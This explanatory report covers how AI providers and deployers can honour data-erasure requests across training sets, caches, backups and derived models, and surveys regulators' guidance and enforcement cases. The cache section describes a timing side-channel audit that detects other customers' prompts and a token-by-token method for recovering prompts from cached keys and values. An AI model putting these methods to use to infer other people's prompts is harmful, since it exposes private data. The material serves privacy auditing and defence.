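A provider can also wait before training on new chats, which gives people time to change their minds. Suppose it waits 60 days and assembles a new training set every 90 days. A chat then enters a training set between 60 and 150 days after the conversation. If the provider takes up to 30 days to carry out a deletion, only requests made in the first 30 days are certain to be carried out in time. The provider can give people the full 60 days by excluding a chat from training on the day they ask for its deletion. Neither OpenAI nor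 Anthropic promises a waiting period on its page about consumer chats. Waiting may also require the provider to store chats for longer, and it doesn't help people who never learn that someone discussed them.

For chats that enter training, the provider needs a record that links each log entry to the training files that included it, the runs that used those files, and the models those runs produced. With this record, the insurer could tell the policyholder that two of her chats went into the March model, leave them out of the next run, and withdraw the March model when the new one is ready. It could also test the March model for the facts in those chats. Without the record, it would have to search every old training file, and some of those files might already have been deleted.

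The record preserves the link between person and chat that de-identification is supposed to remove. The insurer can reduce the risk by using random identifiers, separately storing the table that connects them to customers, and deleting that table when the last model trained on those chats goes out of service. Deleting it earlier protects the policyholder better against a leak, but the insurer may then be unable to find her chats when she asks.

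## How do caches and backups keep erased data?

A company can empty a cache without lasting harm because the system can recompute the contents. Most regulators accept some delay before erased data disappears from backups, because a company can't safely empty those in the same way.

### The model's stored computations

As a model processes a prompt, it computes two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, for each token in each layer. It uses them when it processes later tokens. A prompt cache stores these numbers so that the system can reuse them for a later prompt, up to the first point where the two prompts differ.

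OpenAI says its prompt cache holds these numbers and not the text, but that alone is weak protection. The numbers for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Someone with an unencrypted entry and the model's weights could try every possible first token, keep the one that gives matching numbers, and then do the same for each later token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, recovering a 2,000-token prompt would take at most 200 million small computations. Encryption and a short lifetime protect the policyholder better, and OpenAI says it may store the numbers in encrypted form for up to 24 hours.

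Other providers' cache retention periods are in Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, Google's *Context caching* and Microsoft's *Prompt caching*. The table shows these periods as of the second half of 2026.

| Prompt cache | Usual lifetime | Longest lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, newer models | At least 30 minutes, or 12 hours if the customer pays more | 24 hours |
| Anthropic | 5 minutes after the latest use | 1 hour after the latest use, if the customer chooses this option |
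| Google, automatic | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google, created by the customer | 1 hour | No limit |
| Microsoft Azure | 5 to 10 minutes without use | 1 hour after the latest use, or 24 hours with extended retention |

Cache retention periods have grown. When OpenAI launched prompt caching, it promised to remove every entry within an hour of its last use (*API prompt caching*).

None of these caches is organised by person. OpenAI's customers can't clear entries by hand. Google's customers can delete the caches they created, but they see only details such as the name and creation time, not the contents. An insurer that creates one such cache per claim file should therefore label each one with the claim number, or it won't know which to delete.

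The insurer can also keep the policyholder's data out of the cache. On OpenAI's newer models, a developer can mark where the cached part of a prompt ends. If the insurer puts its standing instructions first and ends the cached part after them, the provider doesn't cache the emails and question that follow.

A prompt opening that many people share carries more risk, because each use can extend the life of the cached copy. If every prompt began with a list of open claims, Anthropic's five-minute cache could keep the policyholder's claim all day as long as someone asked a question every four minutes. After the insurer removes her from the list, new prompts no longer match the old entry, and it expires.

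### Detecting what other people asked

A provider responds faster when the start of a prompt is already in its cache, and this can reveal that someone has sent the same text before. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for this effect in September and October 2024. They sent a long prompt of random letters from one account, then used another account to send a prompt with the same first 95% and measured how quickly the response started. They compared 250 of these response times with 250 for entirely new prompts.

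The audit detected caching at eight providers. Seven of them, including OpenAI, shared a cache between unrelated customers for at least one model. At least five providers made changes after the researchers informed them, and OpenAI fixed the affected model before the results came out. OpenAI now says it doesn't share caches between organisations.

The researchers could check a guessed prompt but could not read an unknown one. Their accuracy dropped to chance when the shared opening was short. Each guess also put the guessed text into the cache, which spoiled repeat measurements. They warn that an attack may be easier if the attacker knows the template and only has to guess the personal details in it.

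Separating caches by organisation doesn't separate the insurer's customers from one another, because all their questions may reach the provider through the insurer's account. OpenAI suggests giving each customer a separate cache key to help prevent customers from probing one another's entries, but this doesn't let the insurer delete the policyholder's entries early.

### Old answers to similar questions

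The insurer's answer cache is more likely to reveal erased data as readable text. In a semantic cache, the application turns each new question into an embedding and compares it with those of earlier questions. If one is similar enough, the application returns the old answer without searching the index or running the model.

Suppose an employee asked last week whether the insurer had settled the water damage claim on Mill Lane. The cache holds the question, its embedding and the answer "Yes, in March". The insurer then deletes the policyholder's emails from the index and retrains the model without them. When another employee asks whether the Mill Lane claim is closed, the application matches this to the old question and returns the cached answer. The deletion and retraining don't affect that answer because the application doesn't query the index or the new model.

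The application's operator decides how long cache entries last, and may set no limit. Searching the cache for the policyholder's name would miss this entry, because neither the question nor the answer contains the name.

The remedy is to record where each answer came from. When the application saves an answer, it attaches the identifiers and versions of all the documents whose passages were in the prompt, including those the answer doesn't cite. When the insurer deletes or edits a document, the application looks up every entry with that identifier and deletes it. Several details can defeat this:

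- **Answers in progress.** The assistant may fetch a passage just before the insurer deletes it and finish the answer just after the insurer clears the cache. The application should check that every source still exists before it saves an answer.
- **Follow-up questions.** An answer may draw on an earlier answer in the same conversation, so it has to inherit the earlier answer's tags.
- **Facts from the weights.** These have no source document. The application should also tag entries with the model version and delete them when the insurer replaces the model.

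If the cache has no tags, the insurer can empty it. The next few hundred questions will cost more and take longer to answer, but nothing is lost. The insurer should delete the sources first, or the system may cache the same answer again at the next question.

A semantic cache that all customers share could also give the policyholder's answer to a stranger, because "Has my claim been settled?" has the same embedding whoever asks it, even though the correct answer depends on the person. The insurer should keep a separate cache for each customer, which also makes the policyholder's entries easy to find by customer number. Gu and colleagues did not test semantic caches but expect similar timing attacks to work on them.

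### Cached search results and web pages

A retrieval cache saves search results so that the application doesn't have to repeat the search. Some applications save only the passages' identifiers. After the insurer deletes a passage, its identifier no longer retrieves anything, although the saved question may still mention the policyholder. Other applications save the passages themselves, and these copies remain after the index entry is deleted unless the application tags and deletes them like cached answers. The operator again sets how long the cache keeps its entries.

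Ordinary web caches hold whole pages or files, such as a chat transcript that the policyholder opened in her browser. Copies may exist on her computer, on an employee's laptop, and on the servers of a content delivery network, a company that stores pages close to users to speed up loading. The website's instructions normally set how long caches may keep a copy. These caches file copies by web address, so the insurer can ask the network to remove a page if it knows the address, but it can't delete copies in people's browsers. The insurer should instruct browsers and networks not to store pages that contain personal data.

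### What regulators accept for backups

Half of the authorities in the EDPB's 2025 check on erasure raised concerns about backups. Many controllers had no procedure for handling erasure requests in backups and waited for a newer backup to overwrite the old one, in some cases after a month. One authority found controllers that deleted data in stages over such long periods that it was hard to say whether they had acted "without undue delay". Some controllers replaced the personal data in a backup with random characters, which removes the data but keeps the file's structure.

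The EDPB's report accepts that changing a backup is not always advisable, because a company may need an intact copy after a ransomware attack. A controller that leaves a backup unchanged should keep track of erasure requests and reapply them, as far as possible, to any system it restores. The report sets no maximum period and says the EDPB may issue guidance on what "without undue delay" means for backups.

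Poland's data protection authority was stricter in its November 2025 bulletin. As quoted in ODO 24's *Data deletion from backups*, the authority says controllers must also delete the data from backups and must choose backup systems that allow this. It relies on Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires controllers to build data protection into their systems. On this view, a company can't excuse a failure to delete data by saying that the backup system it bought doesn't allow deletion.

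The UK regulator, the ICO, also applies the right to backups, but its *Right to erasure* guidance lets a controller put the data "beyond use" until it overwrites the backup on an established schedule. datenschutz notizen, a German data-protection blog, lists four ICO conditions for this. The controller must not use the data in decisions about anyone or in any way that affects them, give no other organisation access, secure the data, and commit to deleting it when that becomes possible. An insurer that took old emails from a backup to fine-tune its next model would break the first condition.

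California's regulation, reproduced in Prighter's *Requests to Delete*, lets a business delay deleting data from a backup until it restores the backup to an active system, or next accesses or uses it for a sale, disclosure or commercial purpose. According to JD Supra, the state's Attorney General has confirmed that this only postpones the duty. But the delay has no time limit, so a business could keep an untouched archive for decades without breaking this rule. The UK approach is safer for the policyholder because it depends on a schedule.

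### Stopping a restore from undoing the deletion

If the insurer's disks fail and it restores last month's backup, the policyholder's emails and chats come back with everything else. To prevent this, the insurer needs a suppression list, a record of what it has deleted and when. The insurer has to store the current list separately from the backups, or the restore may replace it with an older version that doesn't include her.

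The insurer should restore the backup to a system that users and other software can't reach. It should then repeat every deletion made since the date of the backup, clear the caches, and search for a few of the deleted records before putting the system back into service. It can rehearse these steps with an invented customer's data.

Like the marks that keep a document out of the index, the list should use identifiers instead of names. This prevents mistakes if the policyholder becomes a customer again, since her new records have new identifiers. Index entries need the identifier of the source document, because rebuilding the index may give every passage a new number.

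For an AI system, the list also has to cover models. A backup may contain the old adapter that the insurer trained on the policyholder's emails, and an engineer who restores the backup to fix an unrelated fault would also bring back whatever the adapter had memorised. The insurer should add withdrawn model versions to the list and configure its software to block them from loading.

The insurer can delete an entry from the list once every backup that could contain the data has expired. California's regulation expressly lets a business keep a record of the request for this kind of purpose.

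### Destroying the key

Encryption can make a record unreadable in every backup at once. The insurer encrypts each log entry or document with a different key before backing it up, and stores the keys separately. To erase a record, it destroys that record's key. The encrypted data stays in the backups, but nobody can read it without breaking the encryption.

With one key per document, the insurer can erase a shared record, such as the neighbour's email about the policyholder's kitchen, without erasing anything else. One key per person would be simpler to manage, but that email would be encrypted with the neighbour's key, and destroying the key would erase all of the neighbour's other emails too.

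The method works only on copies encrypted with that key. The assistant has to decrypt an email to index it, so readable text may end up in the index, the caches and the host's log. The keys need a backup too, because losing them would make all the insurer's records unreadable. A deleted key therefore survives until its last backup expires. But keys are small, so the insurer can back them up separately and keep those copies for only a week.

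Destroying the encryption key probably counts as a "deletion equivalent" under the Bavarian guide, which accepts making data irreversibly unrecognisable. Key destruction is much harder to add later, because the insurer would have to encrypt or replace its existing readable backups.

### When the last copy disappears

Suppose the policyholder chats with the assistant on day 0 and asks for erasure the same day. The insurer leaves the chat in its log until the routine purge on day 30. A backup runs just before the purge, and the insurer keeps each backup for 90 days. The last copy of her chat therefore disappears on day 120:

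last day = day of deletion from the live log + days the insurer keeps backups.

| Deleted from the live log | Backup retention | Last readable copy gone |
|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | 90 days | Day 120 |
| Day 1 | 90 days | Day 91 |
| Day 1 | 30 days | Day 31 |
| Day 1, and the key destroyed | 90 days for data, 7 days for keys | Day 8 |

A monthly archive kept for a year could extend day 120 to day 395. The host's log and its backups add their own periods.

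The insurer has to answer her within one month, by about day 30, when the chat still has 90 days left in the backups. That deadline applies to the answer, not the erasure itself, and waiting for a backup to expire is not a valid reason to extend it. An insurer that deletes the chat from the live log on day 1 and can explain why it needs 90 days of backups has a reasonable case under the EDPB's report, though perhaps not under the Polish authority's reading. Leaving the chat in the live log until day 30 is harder to defend, because the insurer could have deleted it at once.

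The ICO wants controllers to be "absolutely clear" with people about what happens to their data in backups. The insurer should tell the policyholder which live records it deleted and when, and the date by which the last backup copy will be gone. It should also say that nobody will use the copies in the meantime, and that it will repeat the deletion if it restores a backup before that date. It should not say that it has deleted everything while backup copies remain.

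## Which company in the supply chain has to act?

The policyholder sent her request to the insurer, but the insurer's host and the developer of the base model may also hold data about her. Each company is responsible for the processing it decides on, so the same company can be a controller for one component and a processor for another.

A company's role depends on what it decides, whatever its contract calls it. The CNIL took this position in guidance from June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Commission on Informatics and Liberty adopted guidance*. Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that decides for itself why and how to process data counts as a controller for that processing. If the insurer's host used the policyholder's chats to train its own model, it would become the controller for that training, and she could send it an erasure request directly.

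### Three common arrangements

Many companies use an API to reach a model hosted by its developer. Such a company keeps its own index, log and answer cache, and is normally the controller for all three. The developer is usually the controller for the training because it chose the model's purpose and the training data, as the CNIL explains. The developer is normally a processor when it answers a customer's prompts.

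The developer's API logs are harder to classify. The developer keeps them partly to detect misuse of its own service, and it sets the retention period. A company that imposes a minimum retention period, as Anthropic does for its most capable models, looks like a controller for its safety logs, even if the contract calls it a processor throughout. A processor has to delete the policyholder's chats when its customer tells it to, but a controller assesses her deletion request itself and may have its own grounds to refuse.

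Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, issued guidance on AI agents in February 2026. Under that guidance, the company that deploys an agent is typically the controller, while an outside model provider may be a processor or sometimes a controller in its own right, according to the blog of the software vendor Cyberwerksuite. The deploying company must also document where the data goes, according to Iglesias in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*.

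It is also unclear who is responsible when a customer's prompt draws personal data out of the developer's weights. The developer stores the weights and the customer decides what to do with the answer. The EDPB tells authorities to consider whether companies in this position are joint controllers, which decide together why and how to process the data. If they are, Article 26(3) lets a person exercise their rights against either company.

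A company that downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it and runs it itself controls much more. It is the controller for the index, the logs, the caches, the fine-tuning file and its own copy of the weights. If it rents machines, the hosting company is usually a processor. The insurer's arrangement is similar.

The dispute is about data that the company inherits with the base model. The CNIL holds that if a model is not anonymous, every company that handles it has duties under the GDPR, including letting people exercise their rights. On this view, the insurer is responsible for anything its copy retains from the newspaper article, even though it never saw the developer's training data. Under the Bavarian guide, such a company could often rely on Article 11, and according to the Hamburg authority's paper, the weights contain no personal data at all.

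The developer of a consumer chatbot decides nearly everything, so it is the controller for nearly every component. Someone who asks the chatbot about a neighbour for private reasons is not a controller, because the GDPR does not cover purely personal or household activities. If an insurance employee asks the same question for work, the employer is also a controller for that use, but the developer remains the controller for the chatbot's log.

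More companies are involved when the chatbot acts as an agent, using a person's mailbox, a shop or a payment service. CIANum's *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a note from France's advisory council on AI and digital technology, warns that people may not know which agent collected their data, where it is stored or which controller to ask. The council wants these systems to record the personal data, agents and outside services involved in each task. Such a record would show which companies to contact about an erasure, but it would be another log that the controller has to search and eventually delete.

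| Component | Hosted model through an API | Open-weight model that a company fine-tunes and runs | Consumer chatbot run by its developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training data | Developer is controller | Developer is controller | Developer is controller |
| Weights in use | Developer is controller; the customer's role is disputed | Company is controller for its copy; its responsibility for inherited data is disputed | Developer is controller |
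| Retrieval index | Whoever added the documents, usually the customer | Whoever added the documents, usually the company | Developer for its own index; possibly another company for connected sources |
| Logs | Customer is controller for its own; developer is processor, or perhaps controller for safety logs | Company is controller; a hired host is usually processor | Developer is controller |
| Caches | Customer is controller for the answer cache; developer is usually processor for the prompt cache | Company is controller; a hired host is usually processor | Developer is controller |

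### Complaints to the wrong company

The CNIL makes whoever added a knowledge base responsible for requests about it, so a supplier that sells an assistant with documents already connected has to handle requests about those documents. If an insurer using the assistant connects emails itself, a policyholder has to ask the insurer about those emails.

She may not know this. Suppose the assistant displays the base model's name, and she writes to that model's developer about the disclosure. The developer tests its model without the insurer's index and finds nothing. It can truthfully tell her that the model did not reveal her settlement, but the email remains in the insurer's index. The CNIL accepts that an organisation need not grant a request if it is not the controller for the data concerned, and the GDPR does not generally require it to forward the request to the right company.

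She could therefore lose a month waiting for an answer that doesn't help her. The insurer can reduce this risk by showing the source documents with each answer and giving an address for erasure requests. The developer can explain in its reply that the company running the assistant may have connected its own documents to it.

The CNIL has repeatedly promised guidance on how providers and deployers of non-anonymous models should divide their duties. In July 2025 it said it would publish recommendations for model designers, re-users and integrators in the second half of the year, followed by a public consultation (CNIL, 2025). In January 2026 it still wrote, in its guidance on people's rights, that the promised sheet would appear "soon". For 2026 it again planned to clarify how the GDPR applies to non-anonymous models, according to Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026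 GDPR and AI guidance agenda*.

The CNIL does not appear to have published the sheet, which was not among the latest entries in its list of AI publications on 5 December 2026. The EDPB and the European Commission are also writing guidelines on how the GDPR and the EU's AI Act interact. CIANum expected those guidelines by the end of 2026.

### Telling other companies about an erasure

Two provisions of the GDPR require a controller to tell other companies about an erasure. One is Article 19, which also applies to shared training datasets. It requires the controller to inform each recipient of the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and to identify those recipients to the person whose data it is if that person asks.

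If a controller has made personal data public and must erase it, Article 17(2) also requires the controller to take reasonable steps to inform other controllers that the person wants them to erase their links and copies. What is reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost.

A processor counts as a recipient, so the insurer must tell its host that it has erased the policyholder's chats. The insurer should also instruct the host to delete the host's copies, and the host must do so unless EU or national law requires it to keep them. If the host keeps some logs as a controller, it must assess the erasure request for those logs itself.

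These duties only require informing companies that received the data. The insurer received the base model from the developer and did not send the developer the newspaper article, so neither provision requires the insurer to pass on the policyholder's request about the article. She has to contact the developer herself. She can ask the insurer which model it uses because, according to the CNIL, the right of access covers a model's origin when the controller did not design the model.

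A developer that responds to an erasure request with an output filter may fall outside both Article 19 and Article 17(2) of the GDPR. Article 19 requires notice of erasures the controller has carried out, and a filter leaves the data in the weights. Article 17(2) applies only if the controller is obliged to erase the data, which a developer will deny if it considers retraining disproportionate. Under the CNIL's guidance, the developer would still have to give deployers the means to apply the filter, but it might not have to tell them about the erasure request.

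How far a retrained model reaches depends on how the developer distributes it:

- **A hosted model.** Graßhoff and colleagues point out that the developer needs to update only its own copy. All its customers then use the new weights, provided the developer also withdraws the old version. Answers that customers have already saved do not change. If those answers contain the person's data, Article 19 may require the developer to notify the customers that received them, but it can identify those customers only if it still has the relevant logs.
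- **A model licensed to known customers.** The developer knows whom to inform and can send each customer the new weights. Graßhoff and colleagues worry about the network traffic. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so sending it to 1,000 customers means transferring 16 terabytes. That is manageable for a company that can train such a model. Customers may have more work to do, because they have to test the new version and repeat any fine-tuning.
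- **Weights anyone can download.** The developer can publish a notice, replace the files and ask users to delete the old version, but it cannot reach everyone who has a copy. Users had downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times by March 2025. One company can account for many downloads, so this figure does not show how many companies have a copy, but Meta could not realistically have contacted them all.

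The CNIL recommends that companies sharing datasets track downloads, or provide access through an API where the risk is high. The same precautions would help with models. A developer could require an email address before each download and later write to everyone on the list, but this would miss people who got the files from someone else. Graßhoff and colleagues suggest building an update mechanism into published models, as software companies do, but users could switch it off.

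The person may also be unable to find out who has the model. According to CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, a controller normally has to name the recipients if the person asks, but it may give only general categories if it cannot identify them, as with an open-source release. Correcting false data is harder still because, as Graßhoff and colleagues note, the duty to inform other controllers about data made public covers erasure but not correction.

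### Models in the dark

Even a recipient who installs the update may already have used the old weights to make another model. Graßhoff and colleagues at Karlstad University call these derived models "models in the dark" when nobody can easily see or trace them. Each one can carry personal data to another company, which may then build more models from the one it received.

Fine-tuning shows why a new base model does not repair the models built on the old one. A fine-tuned model's weights are

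derived weights = old base weights + changes made by fine-tuning.

When the developer publishes new base weights, the derived model still contains the old ones. Its owner could add the fine-tuning changes to the new base if the old and new bases have the same structure, but the result may perform badly because those changes were learned on the old base. Fine-tuning the new base from scratch is reliable, but the owner can do this only if it still has the fine-tuning data.

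Developers also merge models, for example by averaging their weights. Correcting one of the original models afterwards does not change the merged model. Companies can also train a new model on another model's answers. The new model contains none of the other model's weights, but it may learn a fact about the policyholder from an answer that mentioned her.

Graßhoff and colleagues stress that these connections do not always run in a straight line from developer to user. Companies combine models and data from several sources, and a model's output can return to an earlier company as training data. A person usually sees only the last product in the chain. Whether she asks its operator or the original developer to erase her data, it may remain in other models along the chain.

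It might help if the companies agreed which of them should make the change, because the company that receives the request may lack the data or computing power to retrain the model, while one further down the chain has both. Graßhoff and colleagues suggest standard procedures for choosing the best place to act. The procedures would also have to specify who pays, since a company that retrains a model for others takes on a cost that the law may place on those other companies.

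The CNIL has built a tool called Genmod that traces some of these connections. The project began with a problem described in the CNIL's *Open source AI project*, that of finding which models might contain incorrect personal data from a training dataset. Users can look up a model to see the models it came from and the models others made from it.

The CNIL (2026) released an updated version of its tool for finding related AI models in August, nine months after the first. The tool uses public information about models and datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, and the CNIL can now update this information every week. A search through all generations of related models takes about 20 seconds on average. Someone who shows that a model has memorised their address can use the tool to find related models that may have memorised it too.

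The tool relies on public information, so it won't show a model that the insurer makes by privately fine-tuning an open one. A published model may also be missing from the family tree if its developer didn't state which model it was built from. A link in the tree doesn't prove that the descendant retained the address, because later training may have overwritten it. The person, or the company that receives the request, still has to test each model.

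### Using a model that someone else trained unlawfully

The insurer is responsible for its own processing even though another company trained the base model. The EDPB expects authorities to assess the developer and the deployer separately, because each controller must show that its own processing is lawful. Before using a model, a deployer should make an appropriate check that the developer did not unlawfully process personal data to train it.

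The check should cover where the training data came from, including whether it came from a personal data breach, and whether a court or authority has found that the developer broke the GDPR. After a public ruling against the developer, the deployer can hardly argue that it did not know. How thorough the check must be depends partly on the risks to the people in the training data.

The EDPB does not require every customer to audit the entire training set, which few developers would allow. For a model that drafts routine letters, the insurer might read the developer's documentation, search for rulings and ask where the training data came from. It should investigate further if the model learned from medical records or the developer refuses to disclose its sources.

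Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must declare that the system complies with EU data-protection law. The EDPB says authorities may take this declaration into account, but the declaration does not prove compliance. The insurer therefore needs its own record of what it checked and why it considered the answers sufficient.

Unlawful training does not automatically make every later use unlawful. If the insurer relies on legitimate interest, the authority has to take the unlawful training into account when it weighs the insurer's interest against the rights of the people in the data. It considers how serious the infringement was and whether technical measures prevent the model from outputting the data. The EDPB's example is a filter or access restriction that the developer built in and the deployer cannot bypass. Such measures help an insurer that uses a hosted model more than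 one that downloads the weights, because an insurer that runs the weights itself can usually remove the filter.

National law can be stricter. The EDPB points to Italy's data protection code, which prohibits the use of data processed in breach of data-protection rules. An Italian deployer may therefore have less room to argue that its safeguards make up for the developer's infringement.

If an infringement comes to light after the insurer adopts the model, the developer may have to notify the insurer under Article 19 after erasing the data. The insurer should then reassess its use of the model, even if its original check was careful. To do this, it must know which version it runs and which of its own models it built on that version.

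### What contracts say about deletion

Article 28 of the GDPR sets minimum terms for contracts between controllers and processors. The processor must follow the controller's documented instructions and help it respond to people's requests. When the service ends, the processor must delete or return all the personal data, as the controller chooses, unless EU or national law requires it to keep the data. Any company the processor hires to process the data must accept the same data-protection obligations.

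In 2021 the European Commission published standard clauses that companies can use for these contracts. Under the clauses, a processor that receives an erasure request must promptly notify the controller and may not answer the request without the controller's permission. If the controller chooses deletion at the end of the contract, the processor must certify that it has deleted the data. The clauses do not mention model weights, embeddings or caches.

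They still cover weights that contain personal data, because the duty extends to all personal data the processor handles for the controller. But the insurer and its host may disagree about whether the fine-tuned weights contain any. A host that considers them anonymous could delete the emails and logs, certify the deletion in good faith, and keep the adapter it trained on the emails. The insurer can prevent this with a contract that explicitly requires the host to delete the adapter, its checkpoints and its backups.

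OpenAI and Anthropic publish API retention periods for stored text, but these don't commit the companies to removing anything from weights. A ban on training therefore matters more than a short retention period for a customer that wants to keep its data out of the provider's models.

The CNIL's suggested update clause covers models because it requires customers to replace the old weights after retraining. The clause it suggests for dataset licences does not by itself oblige those who re-use the data to retrain models they have already trained on it.

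A contract between the developer and the insurer could require the developer to notify the insurer when it retrains a model in response to an erasure request, without naming the person unless the insurer needs the name to find the data. The insurer would then have a fixed period to install the new version, repeat its fine-tuning and withdraw the old adapter. If the insurer supplies its own model to other companies, it would have to put the same terms in their contracts, because its contract with the developer would not bind them.

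## What have authorities and courts ordered to be deleted?

Authorities in the US and South Korea have ordered companies to destroy whole specialised models, such as face recognition software and a payment-risk score. Most of these cases concerned data that a company had obtained unlawfully. For large language models, authorities have so far accepted request forms, filters and promises about future training. No authority or court is known to have ordered a company to remove one person's data from a large model's weights.

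### Models the FTC ordered companies to destroy

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair and deceptive business practices and enforces COPPA, the federal law on children's online privacy. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, argued that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from "either the data or any algorithm developed using it" (quoted in Mintz, 2024). In her view, the FTC's general power to tailor relief to the violation allows it to order a company to destroy an algorithm, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement.

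The FTC first used this remedy in 2019, against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The company had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz, whose takers were told that it would not collect their names or other identifying information. The FTC found this deceptive and ordered the company to delete the data and everything derived from it, including algorithms. Cambridge Analytica had already filed for bankruptcy and did not contest the case, so the case is little guide to how a working company would carry out such an order.

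The 2021 order against Everalbum affected a company that was still operating. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and used its customers' photos to develop face recognition software. According to the FTC, it misled customers about when it applied face recognition to their photos. It also kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, after promising to delete them. Everalbum had to delete three things:

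- the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts;
- the face embeddings (numbers describing a face) of users who had not agreed to face recognition;
- the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos.

Everalbum also had to confirm the deletions in statements sworn under penalty of perjury.

Some of Everalbum's customers had closed their accounts, which is close to requesting erasure. But the order covered the models because of the photos used to develop them, and nobody had to show that a model still contained a particular person's face.

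In 2022 the FTC reached a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children. The FTC alleged that WW had collected data from children under 13 without properly informing parents and getting their consent, as COPPA requires. WW agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any models or algorithms it had built from it.

In December 2023, the FTC ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete images it had collected for face recognition and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell other companies that held them to do the same. Rite Aid had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the system wrongly flagged customers, whom staff then followed, searched or accused. The FTC considered this use unfair because Rite Aid had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. It also banned the chain from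 using face recognition for surveillance for five years.

*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a scholarly critique, argues that disgorgement is often an inappropriate remedy. It separates orders that respond to harm done in creating a model from orders that respond to harm done in using one. In the Rite Aid case, the five-year ban did more to prevent a repetition than deletion did. The chain had bought its system from outside suppliers, so destroying what they had developed from its images would not have stopped it from buying another system.

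In all four cases, the FTC relied mainly on the companies to report their own compliance. A company that breaks an FTC order risks a penalty, but the FTC does not appear to have published an independent check of whether any of these models were deleted.

### The FTC's orders since 2025

Under Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC until January 2025, the agency often required companies to delete data and algorithms, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. The FTC does not appear to have ordered any company to destroy an AI model since then, though it still orders companies to delete data. In 2025 it required the toy maker Apitor to delete children's data when a parent asks (Perkins Coie). Apitor also had to delete its Android users' data unless it had informed parents and obtained their consent. In December 2025 the FTC proposed an order that would require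 Illuminate Education, which had suffered a data breach, to delete children's data it did not need (Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC order underscores growing focus on children's privacy*).

The FTC's March 2026 settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas did not require any deletion. The FTC alleged that OkCupid had given an unrelated company access to the personal data of millions of users, including photos and locations, contrary to its privacy promises. The settlement bars the companies from misrepresenting their privacy practices. Law360 reports that on the day it was announced, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that no options had been ruled out but that "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem".

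Clarifai had trained face recognition models on the photos it received from OkCupid. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, but the company deleted about three million photos and the models, and certified this to the FTC on 7 April 2026 (The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, 2026). OkCupid had handed over the photos 12 years earlier.

### Alipay's scoring model

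In January 2025 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model. The model scored each customer of Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service, to predict whether the customer would have enough money for purchases in Apple's App Store. Apple had hired Alipay to connect payment services to Apple's systems and used some of the scores.

The PIPC (2025) found that Kakao Pay had sent data on about 16 million users to Alipay in 2018 to help Alipay build the model. The data included scrambled phone numbers and email addresses, account balances, and the number of recent payments. Kakao Pay then sent data every day from June 2019 to May 2024, eventually covering about 40 million people. These included Android users, although only iPhone users could need a score for Apple's store. Kakao Pay had not obtained its users' consent to send their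 data abroad, and Apple had not told them that Alipay was processing it.

Kakao Pay had to pay 5.97 billion won (about $4.2 million), and Apple about 2.4 billion won. The order to destroy the model was the only sanction announced against Alipay. The PIPC said the model was built on data that Kakao Pay had provided unlawfully, and that the order addressed the "root cause" of the violation. In its announcement, the PIPC did not discuss whether the model itself contained personal data or give a procedure for checking that Alipay had destroyed it.

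IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* describes this as the decision that made model deletion "real" in South Korea. A 2021 case against the chatbot company Scatter Lab had already confirmed that the country's data-protection law applies to AI training data.

Kakao Pay challenged the sanctions against it and lost in the Seoul Administrative Court in June 2026, as Edaily reported. Kakao Pay argued that it had merely passed information to a partner that was helping Apple prevent fraudulent payments. The court agreed with the PIPC that Alipay was working for Apple, not Kakao Pay, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat*. Kakao Pay could still appeal. The lawsuit did not concern the order against Alipay, so the ruling does not settle whether the PIPC was right to order the model destroyed.

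### Recordings, posts and prompts

In its 2023 case against Amazon over the voice assistant Alexa, the FTC alleged that the company kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default. The FTC said that when parents asked for deletion, Amazon removed the recordings but kept written transcripts in some of its databases. It alleged that this violated COPPA and that Amazon had also misled Alexa users about deletion.

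In the FTC case that most resembles a dispute over erasure requests, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and to delete inactive child accounts, along with certain voice recordings and location data. It also agreed not to train its algorithms on data it had to delete. The settlement did not require Amazon to destroy models it had already trained.

Ireland's data-protection authority, the DPC, also focused on stopping training when it made an urgent application to the Irish High Court against X in August 2024. X was using its EU users' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), this was the first time a lead authority had used such powers against AI training. (The lead authority is the one in the EU country where a company has its main establishment, and it handles cases that affect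 several countries.) X agreed to permanently stop using the posts to train Grok, and the case ended in September 2024.

Because X agreed, the court never had to decide whether the training was lawful or what should happen to a model already trained on the posts.

In February 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea while the PIPC examined it. The PIPC found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a Chinese cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, without the users' consent. DeepSeek stopped in April, and the PIPC then recommended that it immediately have the transferred prompts destroyed, but did not ask it to withdraw or retrain a model. Italy's authority banned DeepSeek's service, and the ban was still in force in March 2026.

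### Italy's case against OpenAI

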